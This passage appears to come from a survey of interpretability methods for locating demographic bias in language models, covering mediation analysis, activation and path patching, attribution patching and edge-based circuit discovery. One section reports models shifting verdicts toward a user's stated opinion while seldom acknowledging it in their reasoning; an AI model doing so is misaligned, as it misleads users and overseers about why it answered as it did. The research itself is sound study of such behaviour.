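Vig and colleagues studied five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. One set of prompts combined 17 templates with 169 professions, as in "The nurse said that". The swap replaced the profession with a word for the gender that goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" became "man". In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% before the swap. Afterwards the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%. They measure the ratio of "he" to "she", which rises from 0.14 to 13.1, and define the total effect as the proportional increase:

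13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

On the scale of logit differences, the score for "he" minus the score for "she" goes from about −2.0 to +2.6.

This change removes the profession as well as adding a gender, so it is not quite a demographic substitution. Because it also makes "he" the natural continuation, the components that carry the effect may handle ordinary grammatical gender as well as the stereotype about nurses.

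The other prompts came from WinoBias and Winogender, two datasets for testing which person a model links a pronoun to. An example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). Here the swap changed only "she" to "he". For each attention head, the researchers replaced the weights that set how strongly the pronoun attends to each earlier word.

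The effects were concentrated in a few heads, mostly in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six that the greedy search chose were all in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so ten well-chosen heads can match the total while the effects of the rest partly cancel out. The researchers had dropped the examples where the total effect was negative and the weakest quarter of those where it was positive. This left 87 of 160 WinoBias examples for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The ten heads may be less typical of the dropped examples.

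Interaction between heads seemed modest. The sum of their separate effects differed from the effect of patching all the heads together by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the swap, which changes a single pronoun and so moves the activations very little. But the total can be close even when individual pairs of heads interact. Yan and colleagues patched pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on WinoBias and found that some pairs had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, while others had a smaller one.

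Vig and colleagues also patched single neurons on the profession prompts. By "neuron" they mean one number in the vector at the profession word, not one of the MLP neurons described earlier. The strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, and about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small were enough to match the full effect. The separate effects of all the neurons added up to only 4.0, while patching them all together, which is the same as swapping the word, had an effect of 112.3. The researchers concluded that neurons strongly amplify one another.

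Much of that gap may come from measuring the effect as a proportional change in a ratio. Suppose 100 neurons each raise the ratio of "he" to "she" by 4.8%, an effect of 0.048. Their separate effects sum to 4.8, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.048^100, or about 109, which is an effect of about 108. On the logit scale, each neuron adds 0.047 and all of them together add 4.7, so there is no interaction. Whether components appear to amplify each other therefore depends on the scale.

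### Retraining only the heads that mediation finds

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, tested whether these methods find useful places to change a model. They compared three of them on GPT-2 small, using the profession prompts and patching at the last token:

- Causal mediation, keeping the ten heads with the largest indirect effects.
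- ACDC, an automated search that tests the connections between components and deletes any whose removal changes the output measure by less than 0.01.
- DiffMask+, their own method, which learns a small set of heads that changes the predicted pronoun as much as possible and the rest of the output as little as possible.

All three methods agreed on five of their top ten heads. Most of the selected heads were in the last few layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suspect that the prompts explain the difference, since Vig and colleagues' heads came from the pronoun datasets. Also, one study patched the output of each head and the other patched its attention weights. The agreement between the three methods is reassuring about the methods, but it doesn't mean that gender bias is located in one place in GPT-2.

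Next, they trained parts of the model further on about 26,000 sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, keeping the rest fixed. The first three results columns give the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.50 means no preference. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Parts trained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
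|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Ten heads from mediation | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |
| Ten other heads at random | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |

On CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences covering many gender stereotypes, training the selected heads reduced the model's preference for stereotypes, while training random heads did not. This is decent evidence that the selection mattered, though the model still preferred the stereotype 55% of the time at best. Heads selected by ACDC scored the same as those selected by mediation. On WinoBias, training the selected heads did no better than training random ones, and training the whole model worked better than training either set. The profession prompts are a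 weaker test because the researchers had used them to find the heads.

Training a few heads harmed the model's general abilities less than training the whole model, as Chintam and colleagues also emphasize. But training ten random heads did about as much damage as training ten selected ones, so the advantage seems to come from changing fewer parameters, wherever they are.

### Race in medical and criminal records

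The same definitions work for models that read tables instead of sentences. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) studies TabPFN, a 12-layer transformer that makes predictions from rows of data, on two datasets. The first covers children who may have a urinary tract infection, and the task is to predict which ones do. The second is COMPAS, a set of records on defendants in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Both datasets record race as one of two values.

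Their framework, MICF (Mechanistic Interpretability for Counterfactual Fairness), uses two kinds of swapped record. A *flip* changes only the race field. For the other kind, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also changes any fields that it predicts race would have affected, such as the number of prior offenses. The researchers then estimated from the data which fields depend on which and discarded the rewritten records that broke those dependencies, about 32% of the medical records and 23% of the criminal records.

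They removed each layer's contribution in turn to find which layer contributes most to the effect of race. Removing layer 10's contribution reduced the effect the most, but only by 1.6%, and no other layer's removal reduced it by more than 1.3%. The effect is therefore only very weakly localized. It may pass through many layers that can replace one another, or it may travel along the residual stream with little contribution from any of them.

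Intervening at layer 10 could nevertheless change the result. For each dataset and each kind of swap, the researchers computed a vector, the difference between layer 10's activations on the original and swapped records, and added a multiple of it to the activations during prediction. They tested each of the four vectors on both datasets. At the strength they chose, the total effect of race on the predicted probability fell in seven of the eight tests.

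The flip vectors reduced the effect of race more, by 9 to 15 percentage points, but one of them also lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points. Vectors from the rewritten records reduced the effect by 2 to 9 points and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. In the eighth test, however, the COMPAS flip vector raised the effect of race on COMPAS itself by about 17 points. Some of the reductions may not be specific to race, because any change that makes the model's predictions more alike also shrinks the difference between two versions of a record.

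### Claims about the model and claims about society

The two kinds of swap measure different things. Suppose a defendant has four prior offenses, and flipping the race field lowers the predicted risk by 2 percentage points. This is how much the model responds to that field when everything else on the record stays the same. Now suppose the Llama model also reduces the prior offenses to three, on the theory that the police would have stopped this person less often, and the predicted risk falls by 10 points. This is still how much the model responds to the new record, but whether it is "the effect of race" depends on whether three is the right number. Nobody can check that, because nobody can observe the life in which this defendant belonged to another race. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their method's effectiveness depends on the causal assumptions behind the swapped records.

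Discrimination research and the formulas above both use the words "direct" and "indirect", so their claims are easy to confuse. In discrimination research, an indirect effect of race might run through neighborhood, schooling or arrests. In the formulas, it runs through an activation. Anderson and colleagues used layer 10 as the mediator and found that their intervention mostly reduced the direct effect, meaning that less of the change passed around layer 10. They interpret this as reducing the effect of race itself more than effects that pass through correlated features, but a feature such as prior offenses could influence the prediction either through layer 10 or around it.

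Résumé experiments have the same limit. Replacing Tamika with Todd measures how the model responds to a name when the rest of the résumé stays the same, but not how the candidate's schooling and career would have gone under the other name. A model could ignore names and still pass on a disadvantage that earlier employers left in the work history.

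## Patching activations by layer, position and component

Mediation analysis can measure how much of a swap's effect passes through one component, but a researcher first has to choose where to measure. The usual approach is a sweep, which repeats activation patching across the model's layers and token positions, each time copying one activation from a donor run into another run.

### The sweep

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure. For a demographic swap, it has five steps:

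1. Run the original and swapped prompts and save the activations from both.
2. Choose what to copy, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, or the output of one attention head.
3. Run the original prompt again, overwriting that activation with its value from the swapped run.
4. Measure the logit difference and express the change as a share of the total effect.
5. Repeat for the other layers and positions, and plot the shares on a grid of layers against positions.

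The share in step 4 is

(Y(patched) − Y(original)) / (Y(swapped) − Y(original))

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalizes the logit difference in the same way, so that 0 means the patch didn't change it and 1 means the patch reproduced the donor's result. Suppose the logit for "Yes" is 0.4 above the logit for "No" in the original run and 0.3 below it in the swapped run. If a patch reduces the difference to 0.05, its share of the change is (0.05 − 0.4) / (−0.3 − 0.4), or 50%.

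Averaging the shifts over all prompts before dividing is safer. Suppose the swap shifts three prompts by 1, 1 and 0.05, and the patch shifts them by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The per-prompt shares are 50%, 50% and 400%, which average to 167%. Dividing the summed shifts gives 1.2 / 2.05, or 59%.

A map of probabilities can also mislead by showing a sudden jump at one layer when the logit difference has been rising steadily. This can happen because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

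A full sweep is expensive. With 18 layers and a 300-token résumé, it takes 5,400 runs for each pair of prompts, before anyone looks at individual heads. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller components only where it shows an effect. Grouping the positions into the name, the rest of the résumé and the final token reduces the count to 54. (Gradient-based estimates can also shorten the search.)

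### Two directions

The sweep above copies swapped values into the original run, which tests whether a component's swapped value is sufficient to shift the answer when everything else starts from the original prompt. A researcher can also do the reverse and restore original values in the swapped run, which tests whether the component's swapped value is necessary for the shift when everything else has changed.

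The results can be opposites. Here is what happens with two heads in the same layer when the shift requires both of them to change, and when a change in either is enough:

| | Copy one head's swapped value into the original run | Restore one head's original value in the swapped run |
|---|---|---|
| The shift requires both heads | No effect | Removes the whole shift |
| Either head is enough | Produces the whole shift | No effect |

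Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to AND and OR gates. Heads C and D from the previous section belong in the first row, so only patching in the second direction would find them. Since nobody knows in advance how the heads combine, the sweep is worth running in both directions.

Papers often call the two directions of patching "denoising" (copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one) and "noising" (the reverse). These names don't suit demographic swaps, because neither the Tamika prompt nor the Emily prompt is corrupted. Stating which run supplied the activation is clearer.

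A component may not be the only route for the shift, even if patching it reproduces the whole shift. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes researchers for calling such a component *the* mechanism when other routes might have been equally sufficient. A late component may also have a large effect because its patched value already includes the effects of earlier components.

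### Reading the map

Here is an invented map for an 18-layer model. The two prompts differ only in the first name, which is one token long in both. Each number is the share of the total effect that appears when the researcher copies the residual stream from the swapped-name run into the original run.

| Residual stream after layer | Words before the name | Name | Rest of the prompt | Final token | Every position |
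|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the input) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 50% | 25% | 15% | 100% |
| 13 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| 18 (the last) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the results in this table are true by construction. Copying every position gives 100% at any layer, because the later layers then receive the same inputs as in the swapped run. Copying the final token after the last layer also gives 100%, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. Copying the name at the input is the same as making the swap, and copying the words before the name changes nothing because they are identical in both runs. These results are useful for checking the code, but they don't show where in the model the swap takes effect.

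Only the middle nine numbers are findings. Between layers 9 and 13, the effect of patching at the name falls from 50% to 5%, while the effect at the final token rises from 15% to 80%. This suggests that attention heads in layers 10 to 13 move the relevant information to the final token. The next step would be to patch the output of each head in those layers at that token.

The fading effect of patching at the name means only that later layers no longer take much from that position that affects the answer. The information may still be there.

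High scores at the final token need careful interpretation, because later layers leave less computation between the patch and the answer, so a strong effect near the end is almost guaranteed. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) patches only this token, layer by layer, comparing prompts that reveal a user's identity with neutral ones to choose where to study the model further.

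### The handoff from the identity word

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, give an example of this handoff. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a persona, such as "You are an Asian student" or "You are a good student", before giving it about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They used 16 one-token identity words and compared ten pairs of personas. For each pair, they kept the 71 to 300 questions that the model answered correctly with the first persona and incorrectly with the second.

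They then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. They scored each patch by the change in the correct answer's logit minus the average change across all four options. Subtracting the average removes shifts that affect every option equally. If a patch raises the correct logit by 0.6 and the average by 0.2, the score is 0.4.

Poonia and Jain found the largest effects in MLP blocks 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. When they patched only the identity word, the first MLP block had almost the same effect as when they patched every position, but the effect fell quickly in later blocks. Only MLP blocks near the end of the model affected the answer directly, so the early blocks acted through later components. This is consistent with the early blocks adding information to the model's representation of the identity word and middle-layer attention heads then passing the result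 on.

Another test supports this explanation. Several middle-layer heads attended unusually strongly to racial words. When the researchers replaced the early MLP output for "Asian" with the output for "good", that attention dropped significantly. Patching larger Llama and Qwen models gave broadly similar results, though in Qwen the 18th MLP block and the first attention layer also mattered.

It is less clear that these components make the model worse for some groups. The model answered 188 questions correctly as the "White student" but not as the "Black student", and 157 the other way round. For "Indian" and "Brown", both counts were 203. Most of the selected differences may therefore not reflect a consistent advantage for either group. Poonia and Jain also report that patching in activations from the neutral "helpful assistant" improved the answers of the "Asian student", and infer that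 the patched components had been introducing bias. But they had selected questions that only the assistant answered correctly. The same patch might have worsened the answers to another 227 questions that only the Asian student answered correctly.

### Following one path

When a researcher patches an early head, the change can reach every later component. Path patching restricts it to one connection, from a sender to a receiver. After the two ordinary runs, there are two more:

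1. Run the original prompt with the sender's swapped output, hold the other attention heads at their original values, and save what the receiver computes.
2. Run the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's output with the saved value.

In path patching, the change in the answer measures the sender's effect through the receiver. Suppose head A affects the answer and head B reads from A. The effect might pass through B, or A might affect the answer directly while B only strengthens or weakens it. Ordinary patching shows that both heads matter in either case, but path patching can distinguish the two.

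Ordinary patching can also miss important heads. Zhang and Nanda tested it on GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had worked out which heads complete sentences such as "John gave a book to". When they patched one head at a time and measured the logit difference, they found only one of the three heads that copy the correct name into the answer. They concluded that finding the whole set required path patching and extensive manual inspection.

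Chen and colleagues used path patching on the search models described earlier to find which heads send gender information to the final representation. In the DistilBERT models, the effect came mainly from two heads in the last layer and less from three in the layer before. They found the same heads whether the swap was male to female, male to neutral or female to neutral.

Replacing these heads' outputs with averages generally reduced the differences in score, but it failed for the documents with the largest differences between gendered and neutral wording. For those documents, the neutral word often also appeared in the search query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?" The swap therefore changed both the document's gender and how well it matched the query. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads carry both kinds of information, so they are not a dedicated gender circuit.

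### When the prompts have different lengths

When two names have different numbers of tokens, the words after them fall at different positions in the two prompts. Copying the activation at position 60 of one prompt into position 60 of the other may then overwrite the vector for "manager" with the vector for "experience", so the patch changes much more than the demographic attribute.

If a researcher can't find names with the same number of tokens, they can match positions by role, copying activations from the last token of one name to the last token of the other, and from "Answer:" to "Answer:". Patching only the final token of the prompt also works, but it shows little about how the name's influence got there. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, cuts the donor's activations to the length of the receiving text and copies them at the positions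 both texts share. This runs without an error but doesn't ensure that the words at those positions correspond.

*It's How You Ask* used GPT-4 to rewrite workplace requests in two styles. One has features that earlier studies associate with women's language, including hedges and tag questions ("don't you think?"), and the other has the more direct features they associate with men's language. For each pair, the patching experiment replaced activations from the women-associated version with those from the men-associated version, one layer at a time, in Llama-3.2-3B. It then measured the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched next-token distributions.

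The average divergence was 6.57 at layer 0, 5.89 at layer 15 and 5.44 at layer 22. The researchers infer that early layers contribute most to the effect of phrasing, and suggest intervening there.

The paper doesn't specify which token positions were patched, and the choice affects how to interpret the numbers. Patching every position in prompts of equal length would have given the same result at every layer, while patching only the final position would have reproduced the donor's output completely at the last layer. The gradual decline fits neither pattern well.

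The prompts also differed in length. One request for help with a sailing instructor's cover letter has 64 words in the women-associated version and 18 in the other. The longer version also calls the instructor "her", which the shorter one doesn't, so the pair differs in stated gender as well as style. If the researchers copied activations by position number, many words received other words' vectors. Such a patch might do more damage in early layers simply because more layers remain to spread the error.

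KL divergence can't rule this out, because it also rises when a patch merely disrupts the model. It would be better to measure how much closer the patch brings the output to the donor's. Until someone repeats the experiment with matched positions, the result is weak evidence that the early layers are the place to intervene.

### Controls for a damaging patch

Disruption can look like success on the logit difference too. In the example where the swap moves the lead of "Yes" from 0.4 to −0.3, consider a patch that damages the model so badly that it has no preference between Yes and No. The lead falls to 0, which gives a share of 57%, although the patch has transferred nothing about the candidate. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits for this reason. Three control patches also help:

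- **A self-patch** copies an activation into the same place in the same run. The output must not change. If it does, there is an error in the code.
- **A same-group donor** comes from another prompt with the same demographic attribute. For a race swap from Tamika to Emily, the donor could be Keisha. If Keisha's activation shifts the answer as much as Emily's, the effect may have more to do with changing names than with race.
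- **A shuffled donor** contains the same numbers as the real one in a random order. It is the same size but no longer has the same meaning. If it produces the same shift, the real patch may only be causing damage.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. It notes that a copied value may be incompatible with its new context, so a patch can fail even at a location that affects the output.

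*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied several such controls to Mistral-7B. The model predicted how members of a group, such as Asian Hindus or young Democrats, would answer questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Robbani replaced activations at the token that stated the person's identity, then measured whether the predictions moved closer to the real answers of the donor's group.

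For combinations of race and religion, patching one head moved the predictions in the wrong direction and did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs of groups. To test whether the patch was simply disrupting the model, Robbani shuffled the 128 numbers in the head's activation. The shuffled patch changed the predictions about twice as much but in no consistent direction, so the harmful shift depended on the content of the activation. Activations from other combinations of race and religion had a weaker effect in the same direction. It remained unclear whether the specific donor group mattered (p = 0.073).

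Robbani's full sweep also shows how easily a map can produce false discoveries. It patched all 32 heads in each of 32 layers, for six combinations of attributes. Each combination had 240 results, from 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions per pair. When the analysis treated these results as independent and corrected for choosing the best layer, four of the six combinations had a significant layer. But results from questions about the same two groups are not independent. When Robbani first averaged the 20 results for each pair, none of the combinations had a significant layer.

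Patching layer 11, which Robbani had chosen from an earlier analysis before running the sweep, passed a stricter test. It shifted predictions for combinations of race and political ideology in the right direction (p = 0.002) and recovered about 42% of the effect of changing the whole identity in the prompt. But that whole effect was tiny. Averaged over groups and questions, changing the identity moved the predictions by about 0.004, compared with a typical prediction error of 0.37.

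### Gender and race in patient descriptions

A donor doesn't have to be a matched version of the prompt being patched. Ahsan and colleagues had OLMo-7B-Instruct write 1,000 short descriptions each of patients with multiple sclerosis and patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Only 6% of the multiple sclerosis patients and 2% of the sarcoidosis patients were men. They then copied the MLP output at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" to different positions and layers in the request for a description.

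Without a matched swap there is no total effect to divide by, so they used a "rewrite score", where p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* the probability after it:

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

If the patch raises the probability from 6% to 53%, the score is 0.47 / 0.94, or 0.5. The average score over six conditions was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the condition's name, such as the end of "sclerosis" in "multiple sclerosis".

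Copying the activation there did not reliably change the patient's gender, but when the researchers doubled the copied activation, every patient became male. The text remained fluent, and in their printed example most of the medical history stayed the same. They repeated the experiment with three other models and also tried to change race. The table gives the share of descriptions with the intended gender or race after the patch, with the race figures averaged over three target races.

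| Attribute, model and condition | One layer | One layer, scaled | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Llama-3.1-8B, multiple sclerosis | 23% | 100% | |
| Gender, Gemma-2-9B, multiple sclerosis | 83% | 85% | |
| Gender, OLMo-2-32B, multiple sclerosis | 96% | 96% | |
| Race, Llama-3.1-8B, hepatitis B | 16% | 66% | 96% |
| Race, Gemma-2-9B, sarcoidosis | 23% | 24% | 91% |
| Race, OLMo-2-32B, hepatitis B | 26% | 24% | 78% |
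| Race, OLMo-2-32B, sarcoidosis | 6% | 8% | 76% |

Before patching, at most 10% of the patients in the three gender rows were men. The clearest evidence that one MLP block can set the patient's gender comes from Gemma and OLMo-2-32B, where the activation the model had computed for "Male" worked without being enlarged. In Llama and the smaller OLMo model, the researchers had to enlarge it, which shows that they could force a change at that block but is weaker evidence that gender normally passes through it.

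Changing the patient's race usually required patching several neighboring layers at once. In OLMo-7B, the best results came from patching up to five layers on either side of the chosen one, or as many as 11 of the model's 32 layers. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that race is more dispersed than gender. Race may also be harder to change, because a model that stops describing an Asian patient may describe a patient of any of several other races, whereas one that stops describing a woman will usually describe a man. Patching several layers also gives a less precise location. Zhang and Nanda found that patching layers together produced a more pronounced peak than patching the same layers separately and summing the effects.

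The donor can also imply gender without stating it. Ahsan and colleagues took the activation for "prostate" from a request about prostate cancer, scaled it up and copied it into the requests about the other conditions. This again made every patient male. An earlier version of the paper reports that the patch also worked outside medicine, changing the pronoun's gender in 25 of 26 sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", which OLMo had continued with a female pronoun. So the block appears to respond to associations with men as well as the word "male".

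These experiments show where an inserted attribute can change the output, but not whether the model's original preference for women came from the same place. Testing that would require removing the information associated with women at layer 18, without inserting "male", and checking whether the proportions became more realistic.

### Models that write before they answer

The methods so far assume the answer is the next token. Many models now write several paragraphs of reasoning first, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. If swapping the name changes an early phrase from "led a team" to "helped a team", that phrase can influence the decision even if the model takes no further information from the name.

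The generated text is therefore a mediator too, and a researcher can separate its effect by combining each prompt with each text. Suppose these are the scores for Yes minus No at the end of the reasoning:

| | Text written for Tamika | Text written for Emily |
|---|---|---|
| Tamika's prompt | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Emily's prompt | −1.1 | +2.0 |

In this invented example, changing Tamika to Emily has a total effect of 3.5. Changing only the reasoning the model wrote gives 3.0, changing only the prompt gives 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 is an interaction between the two. Patching the name while holding the reasoning fixed would therefore explain little of the change in the decision. The reasoning shouldn't mention the name, since Tamika's prompt followed by reasoning about Emily would be incoherent. A real experiment would also need many samples of reasoning for each prompt, because the same prompt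 can produce different reasoning each time.

Holding the text fixed also allows a comparison at every token. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, put the same response after two versions of a prompt and compared the model's predictions for each next token. They studied a user's suggestion rather than a demographic swap. The models read accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the author was in the wrong. One version of the prompt added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

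The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. The models often didn't mention the suggestion in their written reasoning. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found explicit references to it in only 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's, though the search may have missed some.

To decide where to patch, they trained a small network to edit the residual stream at a middle layer so that the model's predictions under one prompt would match those under the other. The prompts can differ in length because the training compares only predictions for the fixed response. For DeepSeek, the network removed 47.8% of the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. A network trained to reproduce the other run's activations removed only 20.4%, so a closer match in activations did not mean a closer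 match in behavior.

The most influential edits were often at the final question, "Is the author in the wrong?", and at filler tokens in the response (spaces, line breaks and punctuation). Im and colleagues then tested these positions by patching real activations from one run into the other, matching positions within the response. Patching both the question and the filler tokens removed 16.2% of the divergence for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens removed much less of it.

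More than 80% of the divergence remained, so these positions carry only part of the suggestion's influence. The proportion could be quite different for a demographic swap, because the suggestion came immediately before the question, while a candidate's name usually comes near the start of a résumé. The model may have combined the name with much of the work history before it starts to write. The result is still a reason to include punctuation and line breaks in the sweep, even though they contain no demographic information of their own.

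## Screening thousands of neurons, connections and sparse features

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts. That is manageable for a few hundred attention heads, but even a small model like Llama-3.2-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons. Patching each neuron once for each of 200 pairs of prompts takes 26 million runs, or about three days at 100 runs per second. Researchers therefore estimate every component's effect first, then patch only the components that look important.

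### A gradient in place of a run

Let a be a component's activation in the original run and a′ its value in the swapped run. Treat the logit difference Y as a function of that one activation, with later layers recomputing as usual. Exact patching measures Y(a′) − Y(a). Over a small enough range, a smooth function is close to a straight line, so

Y(a′) − Y(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇Y(a)

Here ∇Y(a) is the gradient, the rate at which Y changes with each number in the activation. This way of estimating effects is called attribution patching. If a neuron's activation goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and the gradient is −2, the estimated effect is 0.3 × −2, or −0.6. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in one backward pass, so estimating the effect of every neuron and head at every position takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

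The estimate fails when the straight line fits badly. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between the name and the job title. The weight on the name is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the name's attention score minus the job title's, and the head adds 4 times this weight to the logit difference. An earlier component sets s to 6 in the original run and to 0 in the swapped run.

| Run | s | Weight on the name | Added to Y | Gradient with respect to s |
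|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0.998 | 3.99 | 0.0099 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Copying the swapped value into the original run lowers Y by 1.99. Attribution patching predicts a fall of only 6 × 0.0099, or 0.06, because the weight is near its maximum in the original run and a small change in s hardly affects it. Restoring the original value in the swapped run raises Y by 1.99, but attribution patching predicts a rise of 6 × 1.00, or 6.

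Researchers call this flattening "saturation". *AtP* (2024) found that it made attribution patching miss many important components, especially queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. To fix this, the paper recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found overestimates in practice too. Its estimates correlated weakly with exact patching results (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as the true effects.

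*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured attribution patching's error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network, so a component's own activation function poorly predicted whether its estimate was accurate.

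They propose a reliability score based on curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes along the patch. The score is the size of the second-order correction divided by the size of the original estimate, and they suggest distrusting an estimate when its score reaches 0.3. In the example above, the correction is −0.18 and the estimate is −0.06, so the score is about 3. In Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. In GPT-2, it flagged a head that ranked 27th by attribution but 7th by exact patching.

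Adding the correction moved that head up to 12th place. In the invented example, the correction changes the estimate from −0.06 to −0.24, but the true effect is −1.99. Patching a flagged component exactly is simpler, takes one run and leaves no error.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one end of the path with its average along the whole path:

Effect = (a′ − a) · average of ∇Y at the points between a and a′

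In the example, the gradients at s = 5, 3 and 1 are 0.027, 0.181 and 0.786. Their average is 0.331, and multiplying by −6 gives −1.99, the correct answer.

With enough points, this method always matches exact patching if only one component moves. But moving one component at a time takes several passes per component, while exact patching takes one. Zhang and Wang estimate that running the method separately for every head in a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 25 GPU-days per task. The practical version gradually moves the whole input from one prompt to the other and collects the gradients for every component at each step. This is much faster, but it doesn't isolate individual components.

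To trace a demographic substitution, the path should run between the neuron's values in the original and swapped runs. Many papers instead start the path at zero and end it at the neuron's actual value, which estimates the effect of switching the neuron off. A neuron with a value of 3 in both runs may then get a large score, even though it carries none of the effect of the swap.

### Connections and the subnetworks they form

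Edge attribution applies the same idea to the connections, or edges, between components. Because outputs add up in the residual stream, a change in the sender's output changes the receiver's input by the same amount. The estimated effect through that edge is

(sender's swapped output − its original output) · gradient of Y with respect to the receiver's input

This is a fast approximation to path patching. The top-ranked edges form a subnetwork, often called a circuit, and a faithfulness test measures how much of the behavior it reproduces. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define faithfulness as

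(Y(subnetwork) − Y(nothing kept)) / (Y(full model) − Y(nothing kept))

The edges outside the subnetwork take their values from the other prompt. Suppose the logit difference is 0.4 on the original prompt and −0.3 when every edge has its swapped value, a change of 0.7. If a subnetwork with 5% of the edges keeps its original values and the logit difference is 0.26, it recovers 0.56 of that change, so its faithfulness is 80%.

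The shared task compared ranking methods by how far faithfulness was from 1 across subnetworks of different sizes, so lower scores are better. On sentences like "John gave an apple to", with Qwen-2.5, a random ranking scored 0.72, edge attribution scored 0.15, and edge attribution with integrated gradients scored 0.02. But on difficult science questions with Llama-3.1, integrated gradients did slightly worse than plain edge attribution (0.22 against 0.18).

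One team filtered out edges whose scores were positive on some samples and negative on others, and also changed how it chose among the remaining edges. The combined method did well on most tasks but badly on a multiple-choice test with Llama-3.1, where it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for the standard versions with the same kind of patching (lower is better).

### Us-versus-them bias in four models

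In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) used edge attribution to study whether models describe "us" more positively than "them". Their prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", cover 165 identities, including races, religions and Yankees fans. They scored each prompt by the probability of positive next words minus the probability of negative ones. For the second run, they either replaced the identity with "abc" or changed "we" to "they".

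They then kept only the 30 top-ranked edges and measured the difference between this subnetwork's score and the full model's. For GPT-2 Small, the full model's ingroup score was 0.277 and the difference was 0.168. If the subnetwork scored lower than the full model, its score was 0.109, or 39% of the full score. The table gives the same calculation for all four models, using the "abc" prompts. The last two columns show how much bias fell after patching the top 1% of edges and after patching the same number of random edges.

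| Model | Edges | Ingroup score reproduced | Outgroup score reproduced | Bias reduction, top 1% | Bias reduction, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,491 | 39% | 31% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 810,703 | 14% | 24% | 15% | 6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 542,257 | 19% | 15% | 26% | 6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 542,257 | 36% | 29% | 36% | 10% |

Prama and colleagues describe this as a substantial portion of the bias. It is a lot for less than 0.1% of the edges, but keeping only those edges loses most of the bias. The true share may be lower, because this test doesn't subtract the score with no edges kept.

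Their strongest evidence for localization is that removing the top 5% of edges cut the attribution score by at least 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3. But patching the top 5% reduced the measured bias by only 6% in GPT-2 Small and 35% in Llama-3. Concentrated attribution scores therefore don't guarantee that the behavior is equally concentrated.

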